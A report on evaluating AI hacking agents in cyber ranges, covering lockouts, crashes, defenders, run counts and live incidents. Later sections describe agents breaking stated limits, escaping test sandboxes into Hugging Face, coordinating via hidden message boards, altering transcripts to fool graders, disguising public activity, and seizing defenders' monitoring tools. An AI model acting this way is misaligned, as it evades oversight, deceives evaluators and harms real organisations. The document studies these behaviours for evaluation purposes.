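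Weights based on judgement are hard to avoid, but evaluators can make them easier to check. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* describes a procedure for scoring the difficulty of an attack, which would also work for setting penalties for failures. Each score from 0 to 10 has a written description, and a second person reviews the scores before anyone uses the scenario. Irregular also calls one of its weights a "current best estimate". An evaluator who deducts points for crashes could likewise label the deduction an estimate, and publish the ranking under several deduction sizes to show where it changes.

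### Telling the agent what failure costs

An agent can show caution only if it knows the consequences of failure. Otherwise, a test shows only its default behavior. Both conditions are worth testing, because a competent criminal would probably warn an agent about lockouts, while a careless one might give it only a target.

Published tests differ in how much caution they ask of the agent. *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?* told its agent not to guess passwords by brute force against live accounts, and one of the agent's plans limited guesses to avoid lockouts. *AEGIS* (2026), a project on cyber defence exercises, used a modified version of Cochise and told it to avoid lockouts. Dawson and Wood gave their agents a neutral prompt that did not mention stealth. Low lockout counts in the first two tests would therefore be weak evidence of how often an unwarned agent locks accounts.

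*ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a controlled comparison. It tested eight models on 30 web-hacking tasks, with and without a stated limit. In one task, the client forbade changing who owned a helpdesk ticket. The agent could finish each task only by breaking the limit. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 81.1% of runs without the limit and 9.4% with it. Across the eight models, stating the limit reduced completion by 7.8 to 71.7 percentage points.

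The drop in completion makes the agents look more obedient than they were. Caldwell and colleagues also had an AI judge read the runs that did not produce the answer, and estimated that Claude Opus 4.8 broke the limit in 30% of its runs. Estimates for the eight models ranged from 13% to 66%, but are probably somewhat high because the judge flagged some runs that stayed within the limit. In 46 runs, the agent obtained the answer by breaking the limit and then didn't submit it. Whether the instruction was casual or formal made no significant difference overall.

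*Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026), a study of agent memory, also found that prohibitions don't always work. Agents took an unsafe action in 12.9% of trials where a rule forbade it and in 81.0% of trials with no such rule. The two sets of trials used different scenarios, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of the rule.

These studies varied or compared prohibitions, and none told an agent the consequences of a failure. An agent told never to lock an account might avoid trying passwords altogether, while one told that a lockout lasts an hour can decide whether to take the risk. An evaluator could run the same range with three prompts: one that doesn't mention lockouts, one that forbids them, and one that explains how long they last. The range has to enforce the lockout in all three, since some agents will ignore the warning. It is also better to tell the agent that the administrator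 takes two hours to restore a crashed service than that a crash loses it 30 points, because an agent that sees points will know it is in a test.

A general instruction to be careful may not achieve much. In one run that Dawson and Wood examined, Claude Opus 4.8 repeatedly wrote that it should be careful, but it used "careful" to mean saving its remaining requests while it tried more ways around a rate limit.

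### Bugs that look like behaviour

Adding lasting failures gives a range more parts that can break. Nyberg and colleagues' attacking program malfunctioned for several rounds of tests, and they credited their defending agents with blocking it. They discovered the fault only when they added a defender that did nothing and it performed very well. After that, they started each day by running the attacker without a defender to check that its attacks still worked.

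An evaluator testing attackers can use the same trick in reverse by running an agent that does nothing. If services crash or accounts lock during that run, the range is at fault. Before each batch of runs, the evaluator should also check that a scripted attack known to work still reaches the goal. Otherwise, a broken route will look like a weak agent. The builder should cause each failure by hand and check that it lasts and that the repair happens on time. Nyberg and colleagues assumed that their shutdown commands always worked, but some never ran because a message queue was full. If an unlock command failed in the same way, a one-hour lockout would last for the rest of the run and lower the agent's score.

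All this checking still misses some faults. In Nyberg and colleagues' evaluation, the machine where the attacker started was supposed to have monitoring software, but nobody noticed the software was missing until the evaluation was over.

### How many runs are enough

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs on Zero Energy, but its true success rate could be as low as about 78%. An agent with that rate would succeed 12 times in a row about 5% of the time, so 78% is the one-sided 95% lower confidence bound. To show at the same confidence level that the rate is at least 95%, an evaluator would need 59 successes in a row. Likewise, if no run in 12 ends in a fatal crash, the true rate of fatal crashes could still be about 22%.

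Comparing two agents takes more runs. In the worked example, the hasty agent succeeds 94% of the time with a two-hour delay and the cautious one 80%. An evaluator needs about 90 runs of each agent to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. This would cost about $15,000 per agent at GPT-6.2 Astra's median of $168 a run on Zero Energy. Few studies do nearly that many runs. Happe and Cito ran each model five times, and Claude Opus 4.7 compromised an average of 38 accounts an hour with a standard deviation of 20. *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?* stopped after six runs because the last two had produced nothing new, which is a reasonable way to collect examples of behaviour but not to estimate a success rate.

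An evaluator also can't learn about other ranges by adding runs on one range. Caldwell and colleagues ran each model 180 times with a stated limit, but on only 30 tasks, and runs on the same task tend to end the same way. After allowing for this, they estimated that Claude Opus 4.8 respected the limit in 70% of runs, with a 95% interval from 57% to 82%. The interval is almost twice as wide as it would be for 180 independent runs. With a fixed budget, an evaluator will often learn more from ten runs on each of six small networks, with different repair times and numbers of spare accounts, than from 60 runs on one.

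## Adding defenders who detect, remember and respond

A range builder can make accounts lock and services stay down with the right settings, but an investigation needs a defender. RAND argued in June 2026 that evaluations probably have to include active defenders who can detect and counter an attack, because AI agents may soon solve every range made up of passive, vulnerable machines. It warned that such tests are much more complex and expensive to build, and that their results depend on the defenders' skill.

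### From counting alerts to hiring analysts

The simplest option is to let the agent run without responding to it, then count the alerts it triggered. This requires only monitoring software, but the count depends heavily on which software the evaluator picks. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes an exercise in which AI agents looked for weaknesses in a test copy of the institute's own research platform, with the same detection systems as the real one. One agent found a way to reach data it had no permission to read. A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agents' activity, while a more advanced one flagged some of it, including repeated attempts to take on other credentials.

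With a little more effort, the evaluator can end the run when alerts reach a threshold, such as three serious alerts within an hour. If the agent doesn't know about the threshold, this saves some computing but provides no new information, since the evaluator could apply any threshold to the log afterwards. Ending the run becomes useful when the agent knows that a few alerts will trigger it and can change its behaviour. As in a recount of logged runs, the rule should allow for the time defenders need to act, which was 16 minutes for one AI defender described below.

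Automated endpoint detection and response (EDR) forces the agent to cope with blocked programs and isolated machines during the run. *Autonomous Adversary* (2026) tests agents on a network of several Windows machines with endpoint protection running, and also measures how often they retry. Commercial EDR products need paid licences, and vendors can change the products during a study.

AI defenders can also investigate. *ARENA* (2026), a paper on measuring automated defence, distinguishes copilots, which summarise alerts and suggest steps to a human analyst, from agents, which investigate and contain without waiting for approval at each step. A range with no human staff needs an agent, which can be cheap to run. In one experiment by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, model usage for a defender protecting 30 machines for an hour cost $1.31.

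A human SOC is the most realistic option and by far the most expensive. Twelve runs as long as GPT-6.2 Astra's median on Zero Energy would last 185 hours. Keeping two analysts on duty at all times would take a combined 370 hours of work, while the attacking agent would cost about $2,000. Analysts also learn from one run to the next and may be unusually alert because they know an attack is coming. An evaluator with a limited budget could use analysts for a few runs, check whether an AI defender reacts to the same events at about the same speed, and, if it does, use the AI defender for the rest.

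### The same attacker with and without AI defenders

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, published in April 2026, is the most direct test of how AI defenders affect a range score. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 as the attacker throughout. The defender was either the same model or alias2-mini, the small model that had captured almost no flags as an attacker. The researchers tried three arrangements of defenders on two MHBench networks, in one-hour runs.

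| Defenders | Flags captured, 6 machines | Flags captured, 30 machines |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 | 20 of 30 |
| One, protecting a single machine | 4 of 6 | 18 to 21 of 30 |
| One on every machine | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |
| One, with control of every machine | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |

Protecting a single machine did little because the attacker went around it. The small network had two web servers with the same flaw, and the large one had ten. In one arrangement, the defender protected a database that the attacker never reached. The paper credits this defender with preventing 33% of the captures because the attacker missed ten of the 30 flags. But the attacker also missed ten without a defender, so a defender's success rate needs to be compared with the undefended result.

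The researchers then used two more realistic networks from CYBER RANGES, a company that runs exercises for governments and armed forces. One network belonged to a fictional technology company. The other, from a military intelligence exercise, linked a healthcare provider and a government agency. On both, the defender started 30 minutes before the attacker. It also had a description of the whole network and administrators' passwords, while the attacker had to explore the network.

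| Network | Defender | Machines the attacker controlled | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | None, first session | 6 | 5 h 4 min |
| Company | None, second session | 11 | 4 h 11 min |
| Company | Claude Opus 4.6 | 6 | 12 h 9 min |
| Company | alias2-mini | 11 | 4 h 45 min |
| Military exercise | None, first session | 3 | 4 h 10 min |
| Military exercise | None, all sessions | 16 | About 48 h |
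| Military exercise | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 6 h 53 min |
| Military exercise | alias2-mini | 0 | 4 h 39 min |

In the paper's main comparisons, the number of machines the attacker took fell from 11 to 6 on the company network and from 16 to 0 on the military one when defenders were added. Both comparisons probably exaggerate the defenders' effect. On the undefended military network, the attacker needed about 48 hours to take 16 machines and had only 3 after the first four hours, so the fairer comparison for a session of four to seven hours is roughly 3 to 0. On the company network, one undefended session also ended with 6 machines taken. Workstations crashed during that session and the attacker could not take them, which shows that a range can impose lasting failures by accident. The paper also reports that the Opus defender tripled the time the attacker needed, from about 4 hours to 12.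 But the attacker had copied the domain's passwords after about four and a half hours, so the delay to the most important step was probably shorter.

The defenders' actions are more informative than the totals. On the military network, the Opus defender noticed the attacker after 32 minutes and had contained it 16 minutes later. The attacker spent the remaining six hours trying to get back in and failed. On most static ranges, nothing an agent does can make it lose six hours. The alias2-mini defender got the same score on that network without noticing the attacker. It put its firewall rules on its own machine, where they protected nothing, and the network's strong passwords and login limits kept the attacker out.

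On the company network, the Opus defender changed every password in the domain but left the factory passwords on the monitoring system. The attacker got into that system and read the new passwords in its logs. The alias2-mini defender detected the attacker after about 20 minutes, compared with two hours for Opus, but changed no passwords. Four hours into the run, it turned off password logins on its own machine before setting up another way in, and could do nothing for the rest of the exercise. Defenders can also make irreversible mistakes, and if the range had restored this defender's access without reporting it, the defence would have looked better than it was.

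The paper declares no competing interests, but its authors work for Alias Robotics, which makes alias2-mini, and for CYBER RANGES, which supplied the company and military networks. Both companies gain if customers believe that static ranges are obsolete and that small models can defend a network. Those two networks are private, so outsiders can't easily repeat the tests. The authors acknowledge that defenders' performance varies between runs, so a single run isn't enough to measure it. They also think they overestimated detection, because the attacker was noisy despite instructions to be stealthy.

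In a June 2026 follow-up, *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues ran 20 experiments on the same company and military networks, with the attacker imitating five known hacking groups. The attacker won all ten on the company network and none on the military one, whichever model was defending. They concluded that the network's layout alone decided the outcome.

How far the attacker got depended on the defender. On the company network, the attacker captured an average of 4.6 machines against Opus and 9.8 against alias2-mini. The outcome labels hide some of this variation. The researchers counted two captured machines as a win for the attacker in one company run but as a successful defence in one military run, where the attacker broke through after the defender's session had ended. Since the attacker had needed days to conquer the undefended military network, it might have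 failed in many of the military runs even without a defender. Evaluators should include undefended runs of the same length to measure what a defender adds.

### Defenders who switch everything off

In the runs on the 30-machine network where the attacking agent captured 0 flags, the defenders had set the firewall on every machine to refuse connections, which made all the servers unreachable. Their instructions told them to keep the services running, but the score counted only flags, so they lost no points for breaking the services. No business could accept this defence for long. The agent had no machines it could attack, so the result is almost no evidence of how it would do against a company that has to stay open.

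Range builders can deal with this by adding simulated users, who need the services and cause false alarms, and by penalizing the defender for disruption. In their September 2026 study, Nyberg and colleagues did both in 134 two-hour runs. Simulated staff exchanged emails, opened files and used internal websites, and a simulated administrator sometimes logged in to machines remotely, much as an intruder might. For each type of attack step that the monitoring could report, the average chance of a false alarm in a given time step was 1.7% without users and 3.3% with them.

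The study's penalties for disruption and for lost machines determine how sure a defender should be before it acts. The penalty per time step was 5 points for shutting down an office computer and 7 for losing it to the attacker, so shutting it down in advance was worthwhile only if the attacker had at least a 71% chance of taking it otherwise. The penalty for cutting it off from other parts of the network was 2.5 points, so that was worthwhile if the chance was at least 36%. A defender who blocks all 30 machines at the first sign of an attack would rarely meet either threshold.

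The table shows average total penalties with simulated users present, so lower is better. One version of the attacker took the most direct path to its target, and the other explored more of the network.

| Defender | Direct attacker | Exploring attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 2,883 | 10,875 |
| Acts on every alert by a fixed rule | 9,525 | 12,157 |
| Trained agent | 13,205 | 14,270 |
| Agent trained with some false alarms | 5,812 | 8,597 |
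| Human operators | 2,956 | 2,875 |

Against the direct attacker, every automated defender did worse than doing nothing. Most of their penalties came from their own actions, and false alarms set off by users increased those penalties. Attackers also did more damage to some defenders when users were present, perhaps because those defenders were busy with uncompromised machines. Human defenders were much better at ignoring false alarms. Against the exploring attacker, their total penalty was about a third of the best automated agent's, but only five people took part, three against the direct attacker and two against the exploring one. The automated defenders followed fixed rules or had learned by trial and error in a simulator. None was a language model, so the study can't show whether models like Opus would handle false alarms better.

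The penalty for disruption can also be set too high. A defender that minimises its total penalty will then never act, and the range will be static again. An evaluator testing attackers should therefore check that at least one available response lowers the defender's total penalty.

Publishing the effect on users next to the attacker's score also helps. Suppose simulated staff attempt ordinary tasks throughout a run, and the attacker gets no flags. If 95% of the tasks succeed, the defence worked, but if every task fails, the run should not count as evidence that the attacker is weak. Running each defender once with users but no attacker would show how much damage it does by responding to false alarms.

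Defensive actions also need testing. In the first version of the range, isolating a machine also stopped its alerts from reaching the monitoring system, so the defender could no longer see what was happening on it.

### What Microsoft's product remembered

AI defenders in these studies started each run fresh. The clearest evidence of what such studies miss comes from tests by Prinos and Brush at the security company Horizon3.ai, who discovered by accident that their defender remembered earlier runs. They wanted to compare how well two AI agents chose settings for Microsoft's EDR product. They left its automated response, which can contain accounts and isolate machines without human approval, at the default of full automation.

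Resetting the lab's machines did not remove the old alerts, which stayed open in the product's cloud service. These alerts made the product disrupt later tests until their results were nearly empty. To get usable results, the researchers added a clean-up step that closed old alerts and incidents, released isolated machines and lowered the machines' risk ratings. They had to release contained accounts by hand.

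The clean-up removed much of what a real defender would have learned from the earlier attacks. A company's security operations center (SOC) also closes alerts, but it is supposed to investigate them first.

Containment events in comparable tests rose from 111 to 991 in two days. The researchers then introduced the full clean-up, and the next two baseline tests produced 2 and 71. Leftover alerts therefore probably caused much of the earlier activity, but they can't be the whole explanation, because one later test still reached 924. The attacking software also varied its path between tests, and new types of containment appeared in the product's records during the nine days of testing.

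In the tests that followed the baselines, automated response accounted for about 99% of the roughly 4,760 recorded blocks, and the fixed rules the AI agents chose accounted for about 1%. The rules' true share is probably somewhat higher, because the product under-reports how often they fire. Even so, an evaluator who turned off automated response to make the range more predictable would have removed most of the defence.

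The product also aimed its containment almost entirely at the first account the attacker used, and left the attacker's other accounts alone, including administrators' accounts. An agent that started from a different account might have met much less resistance, so a score from a single starting point could be misleadingly high or low.

Whether the clean-up made the tests less realistic depends on whether the intruder has attacked the company before. An intruder attacking for the first time has left no earlier alerts there, so a product cleared of old alerts is about right. A product full of old alerts is closer to what an intruder would meet on a fifth attempt against the same company, although a SOC would have dealt with some of those alerts by then.

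### Memory, variety and false alarms as settings

A defender's memory between runs can change an agent's score considerably. Suppose an agent succeeds half the time against a defender that has never seen it, but only 20% of the time against one that remembers a failed attempt. Over three attempts, it has an 88% chance of at least one success if the evaluator resets the defender each time, and a 68% chance if the defender remembers. The 68% figure is the relevant one for an intruder who keeps attacking the same company.

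But when a defender learns from one run to the next, the runs are no longer independent, and the order in which models are tested affects their scores. One solution is to treat each series of attempts as a single result and give every model a fresh series. Another is to expose the defender to one recorded intrusion, save its notes and alert history, and restore that state before every run, so that each model faces the same experienced defender. Saving and restoring state is simple with an AI defender that keeps its notes in files, but harder with a commercial product that stores part of its memory in the vendor's cloud.

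In sessions longer than eight hours, the software that Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues used had to summarise older messages, and the attacker lost passwords and other information it had already found. Saving important findings to files reduced the problem but did not remove it. A defender running on the same software could presumably forget an early warning before the attack reached its later stages.

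Defenders should also differ from one another. In the 20 experiments by Balassone and colleagues, the time to detect the attacker ranged from 8 minutes to more than two hours, and in three runs the defender never detected it. One Opus defender detected the attacker within 21 minutes but caused five problems by making overly aggressive security changes. A score against a single defender may therefore depend on how that defender behaves. An evaluator could use a fast defender, a slow one and one that monitors the network only during office hours, and publish a separate score for each, because an average would not distinguish an agent that does fairly well against all three from one that succeeds only outside office hours.

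False alarms draw a defender's attention away from the alerts that the agent causes. In a range without simulated users, nearly every alert comes from the agent, so even a mediocre defender knows which alerts to investigate. At the NCSA's SOC, successful attacks caused only about one alert in 10,000. An AI defender can read thousands of alerts, so an evaluator who wants to imitate a human SOC has to limit how many it may investigate.

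Suppose one analyst works for eight hours and spends 15 minutes on each alert, which is enough time to investigate 32. The agent sets off five alerts, and the analyst can't tell which alerts look serious, so picks at random. If there are 100 alerts in total, the analyst has an 86% chance of investigating at least one of the agent's. With 1,000 alerts, the chance falls to 15%, even though the agent behaves the same way. Real analysts don't choose at random, so these figures are only illustrative, but if a builder guesses the volume of false alarms, the resulting detection rate is largely a guess too.

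Defenders should also be penalized for false alarms, and a penalty based on lost working time is better than a fixed penalty per mistake. With a fixed penalty, a defender would consider it just as bad to isolate an unused test machine for five minutes as to isolate the payroll server on payday, even though only the second would disrupt the whole company.

### Why detection should not become a training reward

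A range with good defenders could also be used to train attackers. Developers often improve agents by having them attempt a task many times and reinforcing whatever scored higher. If the score falls whenever a defender detects the agent, training will reinforce anything that prevents detection. That includes working carefully and making few mistakes, but also hiding its activity and interfering with the monitoring.

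The risk is fairly concrete, because agents already attack the systems that watch them. In eight of the ten company-network experiments by Balassone and colleagues, the attacker took over the defender's tool for managing the machines, even though the attacker had not been rewarded for avoiding alerts. The same agents used few of the usual methods of concealment. Training them with a penalty for being detected could teach them to hide, and that skill might carry over to other settings in which people need to monitor the model.

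An evaluator can measure detection without teaching evasion by keeping the penalty out of training. This means excluding the runs and their scores from training data, restricting access to the complete range and its scoring software, and publishing totals instead of full transcripts. Telling an agent during a test that alerts have consequences is much less risky because it does not change the model. Developers can still use the recordings to train defenders, who need examples of attacks among ordinary activity.

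Even without such training, an agent that disables the range's monitoring lowers its alert count and improves its score, although a real SOC might notice immediately that monitoring had stopped. A log that the agent cannot access lets the evaluator count the loss of monitoring as a separate event.

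## Comparing range results with AI agents on live networks

By late 2026, AI agents had broken into enough live networks to allow a rough comparison with range results. The useful points of comparison are which mistakes the agents made, whether and how soon anyone noticed, and whether detection stopped them. This information is patchy because most of the break-ins were accidents that nobody had set out to measure. The main exception is a test that a university agreed to.

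### Professionals and agents at a university

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones et al., 2025) compared ten security professionals with several AI agents at finding weaknesses in a large university's computer science networks. The networks had about 8,000 machines, and real users depended on them. The researchers built one of the agents, ARTEMIS. It has a supervisor that assigns tasks, sub-agents that carry them out in parallel, and a module that checks each finding before reporting it. One version used only GPT-5, and the other used several companies' models as supervisors and Claude Sonnet 4 for the sub-agents.

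The scoring gave more points for weaknesses that were serious or technically difficult.

| Participant | Rank (of 15) | Weaknesses reported | Share that were valid | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 1 | 13 | 100% | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS, several models | 2 | 11 | 82% | 95.2 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 7 | 11 | 55% | 53.2 |
| Codex (OpenAI's coding agent), GPT-5 | 11 | 7 | 57% | 38.6 |
| Lowest-ranked professional | 13 | 3 | 100% | 25.4 |
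| CyAgent (a simpler research agent), Claude Sonnet 4 | 14 | 7 | 57% | 23.6 |
| CyAgent, GPT-5 | 15 | 5 | 80% | 19.4 |

Three other agents found nothing, two of them because they refused the task.

Eight of the ten professionals reported no false positives, while 18% of one ARTEMIS version's findings and 45% of the other's were wrong. In one case, ARTEMIS reported that it had logged in with default passwords, but the logins had failed and the server had sent it back to the login page. An agent in a range usually discovers such a mistake when it has no flag to submit. On a live network, an intruder could keep making plans based on access it doesn't have.

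Capture-the-flag scores were a poor guide to these results. On Cybench, a public set of capture-the-flag tasks, GPT-5 solved 48.6% in ARTEMIS and 45.9% in CyAgent, a difference that Lin and colleagues attribute to chance. On the university network, the same two setups scored 53.2 and 19.4. ARTEMIS adds planning and note-taking to a model, not knowledge of hacking, and short puzzles on one machine need little planning. Within CyAgent, GPT-5 beat Claude Sonnet 4 on Cybench but finished just behind it on the live network, a reversal that could easily be luck with one run each.

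The university's IT staff knew about the test and manually approved flagged actions that would normally have been blocked. Even this live test therefore removed the main consequence of being noticed, much as a static range does. The professionals had the same advantage, so the ranking is a reasonable comparison of skill at finding weaknesses, but it doesn't show who would have lasted longest against a SOC. ARTEMIS ran up to eight sub-agents at once, so it may have needed more of these approvals than a person working alone, but the paper's main text doesn't give the number.

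The test offers some evidence about crashes and lockouts. A researcher watched each agent throughout and could end its session for unsafe activity, including locking accounts and causing outages. Lin and colleagues saw no unsafe activity from any participant, human or AI. The sample is small, but it shows that an agent can spend ten hours on a real network and find serious weaknesses without doing obvious damage.

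### Four alarms in the Hugging Face case

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents had been working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks, in environments without direct internet access. According to OpenAI, 198 of these tasks have never been solved by any model. Agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat, and many turned to Artifactory, a shared server that supplied them with software packages. They used it to leave each other messages, and then to reach the internet.

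Somebody, or some piece of software, noticed the agents on at least four occasions.

| Date | What raised the alarm | Response | Effect on the agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A scan of OpenAI's research network | Staff investigated and let the run continue | None |
| 4–5 July | An outage of Artifactory | OpenAI took the server offline | They lost internet access for two to three days |
| 11–13 July | Several signals at Hugging Face | Hugging Face cut off network access | They lost Hugging Face |
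| 19 July | Unusual account activity at OpenAI | Responders began stopping the runs | The runs ended |

The agents had held administrator rights on Artifactory for less than a day when the first alarm came. Responders traced the scan to ExploitGym and noticed that the agents were using the server to exchange messages. But the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run, and the agents kept their access for another week.

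The agents lost their foothold because they sent Artifactory so much traffic that it stopped working late on 4 July. Staff who came to repair it found an unauthorised administrator account and took the server offline. The scan had produced a proper security alert without harming the agents, but an ordinary outage exposed them because somebody had to find out why the server was down. A range that restarts crashed services automatically would have removed the more damaging of these two mistakes.

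OpenAI rebuilt the server, which erased the agents' messages, and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. Shortly after midnight on 8 July, agents were on the internet again through a different flaw, and later that day they set up a new message board. OpenAI notes that the unreleased research model behind most of the attack had been trained while the earlier board and internet route existed. The agents' tendency to look for such routes may therefore have survived the rebuild.

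### A weekend inside Hugging Face

Staff from METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, and the nonprofit Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents did next. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the new message board and about 700 joined the attack. They mainly wanted to learn how ExploitGym was graded. The agents already knew how to produce the right answers but believed a grader would read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating. OpenAI had no such check, so they could have passed without attacking anyone.

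METR relied on AI agents to read most of its about 1,300 very long transcripts. The model it used, GPT-5.6 Sol, made errors in the analysis and was also one of the two models involved in the attack. The overall counts and dates are probably more reliable than the accounts of what particular agents were thinking.

According to OpenAI's record of events, an agent first ran a command on a Hugging Face server at 16:07 UTC on Saturday 11 July. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) lists the last recorded action at 14:14 UTC on Monday 13 July, after the security team had cut off network access. In the intervening period of about 46 hours, the agents gained administrator rights over several groups of servers and copied private code.

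Hugging Face's defences detected them. Several monitoring tools raised signals, and an AI system combined these into a picture of an attack. But it did not rate the attack as urgent, so nobody on call was paged. Anzenna, a security company that analysed Hugging Face's timeline, points out that Hugging Face has not said when the combined alert appeared, which makes it impossible to calculate how long the error delayed the response. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that a serious alert now pages somebody within minutes on any day of the week. The weekend timing may also have mattered, as it seemed to at NCSA.

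Hugging Face found that most of the roughly 17,600 recovered actions failed, as reported in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). Anzenna lists some of the obstacles. A filter rejected the agents' first approach, so they found one that the filter did not cover. The cloud provider's permissions blocked every attempt to change something, and two attempts to connect to the main database timed out. Anzenna argues that the agents lose nothing when an attempt fails, but that it still takes up defenders' attention. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), Hugging Face similarly says that agents can test more paths than a human attacker, replace the failed ones faster, and leave defenders with more evidence to interpret.

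These figures put a rough upper limit on h, the chance that a failed try ends the operation. If most of the actions failed, there were at least 8,800 failures. The agents took 4,914 of the actions before they had touched Hugging Face's systems. Even if all of those failed, about 3,900 failures came later and led to one eviction, so h would be less than 0.03% per failed action. If h were 5%, as in earlier examples, an intruder would have less than a 1% chance of surviving 100 failures.

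The estimate is useful for little beyond ruling out high values. Some of the later actions ran on machines outside Hugging Face, and others were probably invisible to its defences. Anzenna warns against calculating any neat failure rate from the total, since the actions fall into about 6,280 clusters of related activity. Hugging Face's system also combined many weak signals to reach its conclusion, which is closer to a threshold than to a constant risk of detection for each failure. A smaller attack with the same failure rate might never have reached that threshold.

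The agents showed some restraint. They marked every destructive command they sent to the cloud provider as a dry run, which simulates a command without carrying it out. According to Forlini, Adrien Carreira, who co-wrote Hugging Face's timeline, told readers that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". It is hard to tell whether the agents were being cautious or had no interest in breaking things, since they were after information. In either case, a range with no penalty for crashes would not have given them credit for this restraint.

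It is also unclear how much of the attack Hugging Face stopped. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at once. All 11 agents that METR identified as the main coordinators had stopped by early that day. METR thinks something outside the agents' control probably ended their runs, but doesn't know what. The attack was already shrinking when Hugging Face cut off the remaining agents, and there is no way to know how far the coordinators would have got if they had kept running.

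Not all the remaining agents recognised that defenders had locked them out. One noticed that its stolen credential no longer worked and told the others. Another received an error message, concluded that the server was probably overloaded, and planned to wait for it to recover. An evaluator could test this by locking an agent out partway through a run and recording how long it takes to recognise the lockout.

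### Agents that can afford to lose a run

The collective treated failure differently than a single agent in a range does. Some agents volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own runs but give the others useful information. METR describes "recruiters" that looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to take part. A number of agents crashed their own machines this way.

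When agents share what they learn, a failure that ends one agent's run doesn't necessarily stop the group. Suppose ten agents each get one try at a stage, with a 10% chance of success, and a failed try ends that agent's run. The group has about a 65% chance that at least one member succeeds and shares the method. A single agent that could retry after each failure would have the same chance over ten tries. A range that gives each agent a separate copy of the network would record, on average, nine failed runs and one success.

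The group cannot spread every kind of loss in this way. When Hugging Face revoked the stolen credentials, it shut out all the remaining agents at once, including those that had made no mistakes. An evaluator applying a single-agent score to a group should therefore use a much lower h for crashes, which remove one agent each, but not for alerts that lead to eviction, which can remove them all. The risk of eviction may even be higher for a group, because 700 agents produce more detectable activity than one.

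### Five and a half hours after an alert

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI's evaluations were still running. On 19 July, agents using another unreleased model found a stolen key and code that earlier agents had left on Artifactory, and used them to regain administrator rights. Defenders can only remove what they know about, and OpenAI did not yet know about the theft.

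A monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC. Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37, five hours and 34 minutes later. In between, agents read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets, took full control of the machine underneath Artifactory, and created a new administrator account. One agent completed its original hacking task at 17:34.

An evaluator would score this as a failure if the run ended at the first alert, but as a success if it ended when responders acted. The delay between the two was longer than GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on Zero Energy. A defended range that assumes a response within minutes of every alert would be much stricter than OpenAI's own network was that day, even though the company had already dealt with two related alarms.

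OpenAI says its current system for monitoring the models' reasoning would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, but OpenAI designed the test behind the claim after it knew what to look for. Ordinary victims also can't see an attacker's reasoning, so this kind of alarm is of little use for estimating how long an intruder would last on their networks.

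OpenAI's list of events includes several failed attempts. In one, an agent failed to connect a disk, then succeeded on its second try. The list doesn't include totals for crashes, lockouts or blocked commands. These would be more useful to range builders than most of the technical detail, because builders could compare them directly with a range's logs.

### Tests that reached the outside world

The incident in AISI's July tests began on the 25th, and AISI did not notice it until the 28th. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in the 10 affected runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2, in 1 of its 35 runs. AISI's announcement does not include a count of the ordinary failures inside the ranges.

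The maintainer of the public software project, who decides which changes it accepts, stopped the most serious attempt by refusing the agent's malicious code. No software had stopped it by then. The refusal blocked one route, but the agent kept its accounts and internet access. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity.

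The agent used an anonymity network to get around restrictions on GitHub, and AISI's monitoring detected the unusual traffic. Within about an hour of the alert, AISI had ended every run and isolated the machines involved. Recovering from an obstacle usually counts in an agent's favour in a range, but here it got the agent detected. An evaluator could measure how often this happens by recording how many alerts come from first attempts and how many from attempts to get around a failure.

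AISI's fast response is a poor estimate of how quickly a victim would react, because AISI was running the agents and could switch them off. OpenAI could do the same on 19 July. Nobody running a criminal's agents would be trying to stop them, and a victim can only remove them from the machines it controls. The Hugging Face intrusion is the only unplanned case here in which an outside organisation found the agents on its own network and evicted them.

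Anthropic had similar accidents. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these four cases.

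If an agent believes that its environment is not real, it has no reason to avoid crashing a server or alerting a SOC. It may then behave on a live network exactly as it would in a static range. These incidents would be poor evidence of how the same model would behave if it knew that failure had lasting consequences.

The other cases are less clear. AISI cannot say when its agents understood that they were dealing with real people. At Hugging Face, many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, but their reasoning was mostly about the grader. METR found agents trying to alter their own transcripts, and in every case it saw, they wanted to fool the automated grader, not a human. They tried hard to avoid being caught by this nonexistent grader and apparently worried much less about the real security team. An agent told to avoid that team's notice might have failed less often,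 or at least less noticeably.

### What known incidents leave out

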